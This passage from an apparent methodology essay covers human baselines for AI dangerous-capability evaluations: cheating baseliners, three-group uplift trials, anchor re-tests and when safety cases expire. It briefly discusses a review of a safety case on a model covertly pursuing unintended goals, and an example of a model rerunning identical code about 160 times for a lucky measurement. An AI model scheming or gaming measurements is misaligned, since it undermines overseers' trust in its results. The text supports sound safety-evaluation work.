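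An amnesty alone would probably not be enough. If cheats confessed at the rate Xu and Malkin saw on Mechanical Turk (17 out of 39), there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of five cheats confessed.

To measure the catch rate, an evaluator can pay a few testers to cheat in a rehearsal. If the monitors catch 10 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 30 to 70 per cent. At 30 per cent, if five people cheated, the monitors would miss all of them 17 per cent of the time. The catches may also not be independent, since monitors who can't see phones will miss everyone who uses one.

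Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) checked their human experts for AI use in *ABC-Bench*, a set of three computer-based biology tasks. They used screenshots from the freelancing site Upwork and compared each submission with answers from AI models. The comparison works best when models make recognisable mistakes. It should become less useful as models improve, because correct answers tend to look alike.

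If the evaluator can't get the upper limit below the overturning share, the baseline doesn't support the claim. The developer can test new people under closer supervision, or stop arguing that the model lacks the capability and rely on safeguards instead.

### A trial with three groups

A trial can measure the aided rate directly if it has one group with no AI, one that can use any public AI and one with the new model. Amazon's study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* had three groups, but none had public AI.

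Suppose novices complete a proxy task 10 per cent of the time without AI, 26 per cent with public AI and 34 per cent with the new model. Comparing each pair of groups measures a different effect.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Gain | People per group for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI against no AI | What existing tools already add | 16 points | About 87 |
| New model against no AI | Total uplift over unaided work | 24 points | About 43 |
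| New model against public AI | Marginal risk | 8 points | About 510 |

The trial needs about 510 people in each AI group and 43 in the group without AI, or 1,063 in all. A trial of the new model against no AI needs 86. Liu and colleagues paid $200 per person for a task of up to five hours. At that rate, fees alone would be about $213,000 for the larger trial and $17,000 for the smaller one.

To show that the marginal risk is small, a developer can set a limit in advance and try to rule out any larger gain. If the new model adds nothing to public AI, a study with about 300 people in the new-model group and 300 in the public-AI group has an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points or more.

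*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. This would raise the required sample size from 510 to about 870, but it reduces the risk of claiming effects that don't exist. For an inability argument, the upper end of the confidence interval is more informative than a non-significant result.

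Hidden AI use does less harm in this design. If members of the no-AI group use public chatbots, the gap between them and the other two groups shrinks, but the comparison between public AI and the new model doesn't change, because nobody outside the study can get an unreleased model. The public-AI group also supplies the aided rate for the overturning calculation. If the no-AI group scored 14 per cent, the public-AI group scored 26 per cent, and a quarter of the no-AI group had used public AI, the corrected no-AI rate would be (14 − 0.25 × 26) / 0.75, or 10 per cent.

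People who refuse to work without AI can also take part. The evaluator assigns them at random to one of the two AI groups, and assigns everyone else at random to all three groups. Comparisons with the no-AI group include only people who were willing to join it, so they provide no evidence about the people who refused.

### Re-testing on anchor tasks

An evaluator can give new people only a fixed sample of the tasks, say 20 of the 100, instead of repeating the whole baseline. Psychologists call these tasks anchors.

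Publishers of intelligence tests have a similar problem, because a score only has meaning relative to the people tested to set the norm. When they revise a test, they recruit a new sample and reset the average to 100. When researchers have given the same people an old and a new version, those people have usually scored higher against the old norms. In the United States, the norms went out of date by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Items that appear in both versions put the two sets of scores on one scale.

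*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses human data to define a scale, much like the metre or the degree Celsius, and argues that the choice of reference matters less than how the test places people and models on the scale. On this view, an old baseline can still serve as a fixed reference point after it stops describing current people, provided that anchors connect it to newer results.

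The link between two sets of test results can be weak if they have few tests or models in common. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes combining its own test results with public ones in a single capability index. Few tests and models appeared in both sets, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

The size of the original group also limits what a re-test can detect. If people's scores on the 20 anchor tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points and 30 people took them originally, a re-test with 30 new people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 11 points. Adding more new people can't reduce that detectable shift below about 8 points, because the uncertainty in the original average remains. An evaluator who plans to re-test should therefore give the anchor tasks to extra people at the start, while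 it is still possible.

A re-test can't show why the novice pass rate has shifted. If new novices follow the same rules and pass 36 per cent of the anchor tasks instead of 30, they may search better, see more AI text in their results, or cheat more. If they work under close supervision and pass 22 per cent, either some of the original group cheated or novices have lost skill. A developer arguing from inability should use 22 per cent until it knows more. Against that baseline, the model's 25 per cent would no longer count as worse than novices.

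The evaluator should also run the same old open-weight model on the anchor tasks each time. Its weights don't change, so if its score moves by more than chance would explain, something about the test has changed. The anchor tasks must stay secret, or new models may learn the answers in training. The evaluator should replace a few at a time so that the old and new sets overlap.

Medical researchers sometimes use patients from earlier trials as a control group. They usually require that the old trial was recent, admitted the same kind of patient and measured the same outcome in the same way. Many then count each old patient as a fraction of a new one. Suppose a baseline's original 30 novices averaged 30 per cent and 30 new ones average 36. If each old result counts for a third of a new one, the combined figure is (10 × 30 + 30 × 36) / 40, or 34.5 per cent. This is reasonable when the groups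 differ a little, but if they differ a lot, the old results should probably not count.

### When the argument should expire

Someone has to decide in advance when a re-test is due, because a developer whose model has passed has little reason to look for flaws in the result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state and justify how long it stays valid. They also want it to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid, since the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which the developer is working to add.

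*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each reason to doubt a safety argument. The record includes the event that would trigger the doubt and whether the doubt arises once, at intervals or continuously. For a human baseline, the triggers depend on how the developer uses the baseline.

- If the bar is what unaided people could do at a fixed date, progress in public AI doesn't make it stale. The argument should expire when someone gets a higher score out of the model, for example with a better set of tools around it, or when the tasks leak.
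- If the claim is that the model adds little to public AI, it should expire when a rival withdraws its model or tightens the safeguards on it, because people then have less to fall back on. It also needs an end date. Six months would be reasonable, given what the practitioners said about how fast users learn.
- If the bar is an expert with AI tools, it should expire within months in a field like software, though the main cost of keeping an old one is false alarms.

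All three should also expire if new evidence suggests that the share of participants who secretly used AI could exceed the share that would overturn the conclusion, or if a re-test moves the baseline past the model's score.

A short list of events that trigger an update is better than constant updating. One person can periodically check for an event such as a rival withdrawing a model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) supports safety cases that change with the evidence, but warns that they need continuous collection, checking and version tracking, and that doing this for the largest systems will require automation and common standards that don't yet exist.

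### When the baseline hardly matters

Much of this work is unnecessary if the model is far from the baseline. Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to speed up code for training a small AI model as much as possible while still passing the code's correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold, but doesn't say whether this researcher has AI tools or how it arrived at the figure.

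That omission would have mattered in May 2025. The argument that Opus 4 fell short of a skilled person compared 3 with 4, and a human figure inflated by a third would have been enough to produce the whole gap. Eleven months later, the same baseline was almost irrelevant for Mythos Preview, because the human figure would have to be 13 times too low to change the conclusion that the model does better. Hidden AI use would have made the human figure too high, so it can't explain an error like that.

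Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speed-up of real training. Anthropic considers the comparisons with earlier models and with a skilled person on the same task more informative.

Hidden AI use wouldn't undermine the results of Liu and colleagues either. Their biologists averaged 33, 22 and 20 per cent on the three tasks, and every model beat the median expert on the tasks it didn't refuse. If some experts secretly used AI, the true gap was even larger. It is more plausible that the experts did worse than they could have. They spent 175 hours on 34 scored attempts, or about five hours each, which was the maximum, so many probably ran out of time. Pay of roughly $40 an hour may also have limited their effort. Developers who conclude that a model has surpassed the experts should check for weak effort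 and short deadlines, while those who conclude that it hasn't should check for hidden AI use.

A wide gap between the novices and the model makes the conclusion harder to overturn. Suppose novices pass 30 per cent of the tasks, the model passes 2 per cent, and people using AI pass 60 per cent. For the novices' true unaided rate to be as low as the model's, 28/58 of them, or 48 per cent, would have to have cheated by using AI. Only a study with almost no supervision could have that many cheats without anyone noticing.

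### Cost, scarce experts and secrecy

The three-group trial and the re-tests are the expensive parts of this approach, though developers may object that all of it is too expensive. The overturning calculation takes almost no work, since it needs only numbers the developer already has and a guess at the aided rate. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that shared task libraries, with several organisations contributing tasks, would bring "huge economies of scale". The same could apply to anchors, because one group of new baseliners could update the baseline for every developer who uses the same tasks. An outside review also takes time, but it is feasible. The review of Google DeepMind's argument took six people about one day a week for three months.

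The problem is harder when experts are scarce. Liu and colleagues scored between 9 and 13 experts per task. If the share of cheats needed to overturn a claim is one in seven, one cheat among nine experts leaves the claim standing and two overturn it, so there is too little data for a strong statistical argument about the share of cheats. But a group this small is easier to watch, and supervising nine people in one room for five hours costs far less than recruiting another hundred, if they can all travel there. For the rarest specialists, an evaluator may have only two or three people and should describe the results as examples of what an expert did.

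Secrecy makes it hard to publish tasks and detailed results, particularly in biology, but it doesn't justify withholding the overturning share. The baseline, the model's score, the aided rate and the upper limit on hidden use contain no information about how to make a weapon. For material that can't be published, Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which a small group of vetted reviewers sees more than the public does, and one practitioner suggested advisory boards of subject experts. Anchor tasks would suit this arrangement, since they have to stay secret and a government institute could hold them.

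### Doing without a human baseline

If evaluators can't get a sound baseline, they can test parts of the threat directly. Liu and colleagues scored models against people, but they also ran one model's scripts on a laboratory robot, and the experiment worked in all three attempts. This result doesn't depend on who the baseliners were. But three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30 per cent, and the experiment tested one step under favourable conditions. In cybersecurity, evaluators can go further by letting a model attack a realistic copy of a defended network, but biology has no safe equivalent.

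A direct test also doesn't measure uplift, so evaluators who are mainly worried about novices can't drop the human comparison entirely.

The remaining option is expert judgement, which McCaslin and colleagues accept as a reference point if the developer explains how it obtained it. Anthropic relied mainly on such judgement to conclude that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Staff had used the model extensively, and it didn't seem close to replacing senior researchers. Formal tests no longer helped because the model did very well on any task defined clearly enough to score. Anthropic supported the judgement with examples of the model's failures, such as rerunning identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement.

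Baseliners who use AI can't contaminate an expert judgement like this one, but outsiders have no way to check it. Anthropic says it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and that it holds the conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. Experts still have to consider what people could do without AI. In one outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine learning research. The test had no direct human baseline, so the testers used a simplified version of the task to estimate that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week.

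Expert judgement is easier to trust if the experts say beforehand how they would judge the evidence. One practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that, before a study starts, researchers ask subject experts and decision-makers how well its tasks represent the real threat and what the possible results would mean. A company could similarly ask its own staff to write down which observations in the next six months would convince them that the model had crossed the threshold.
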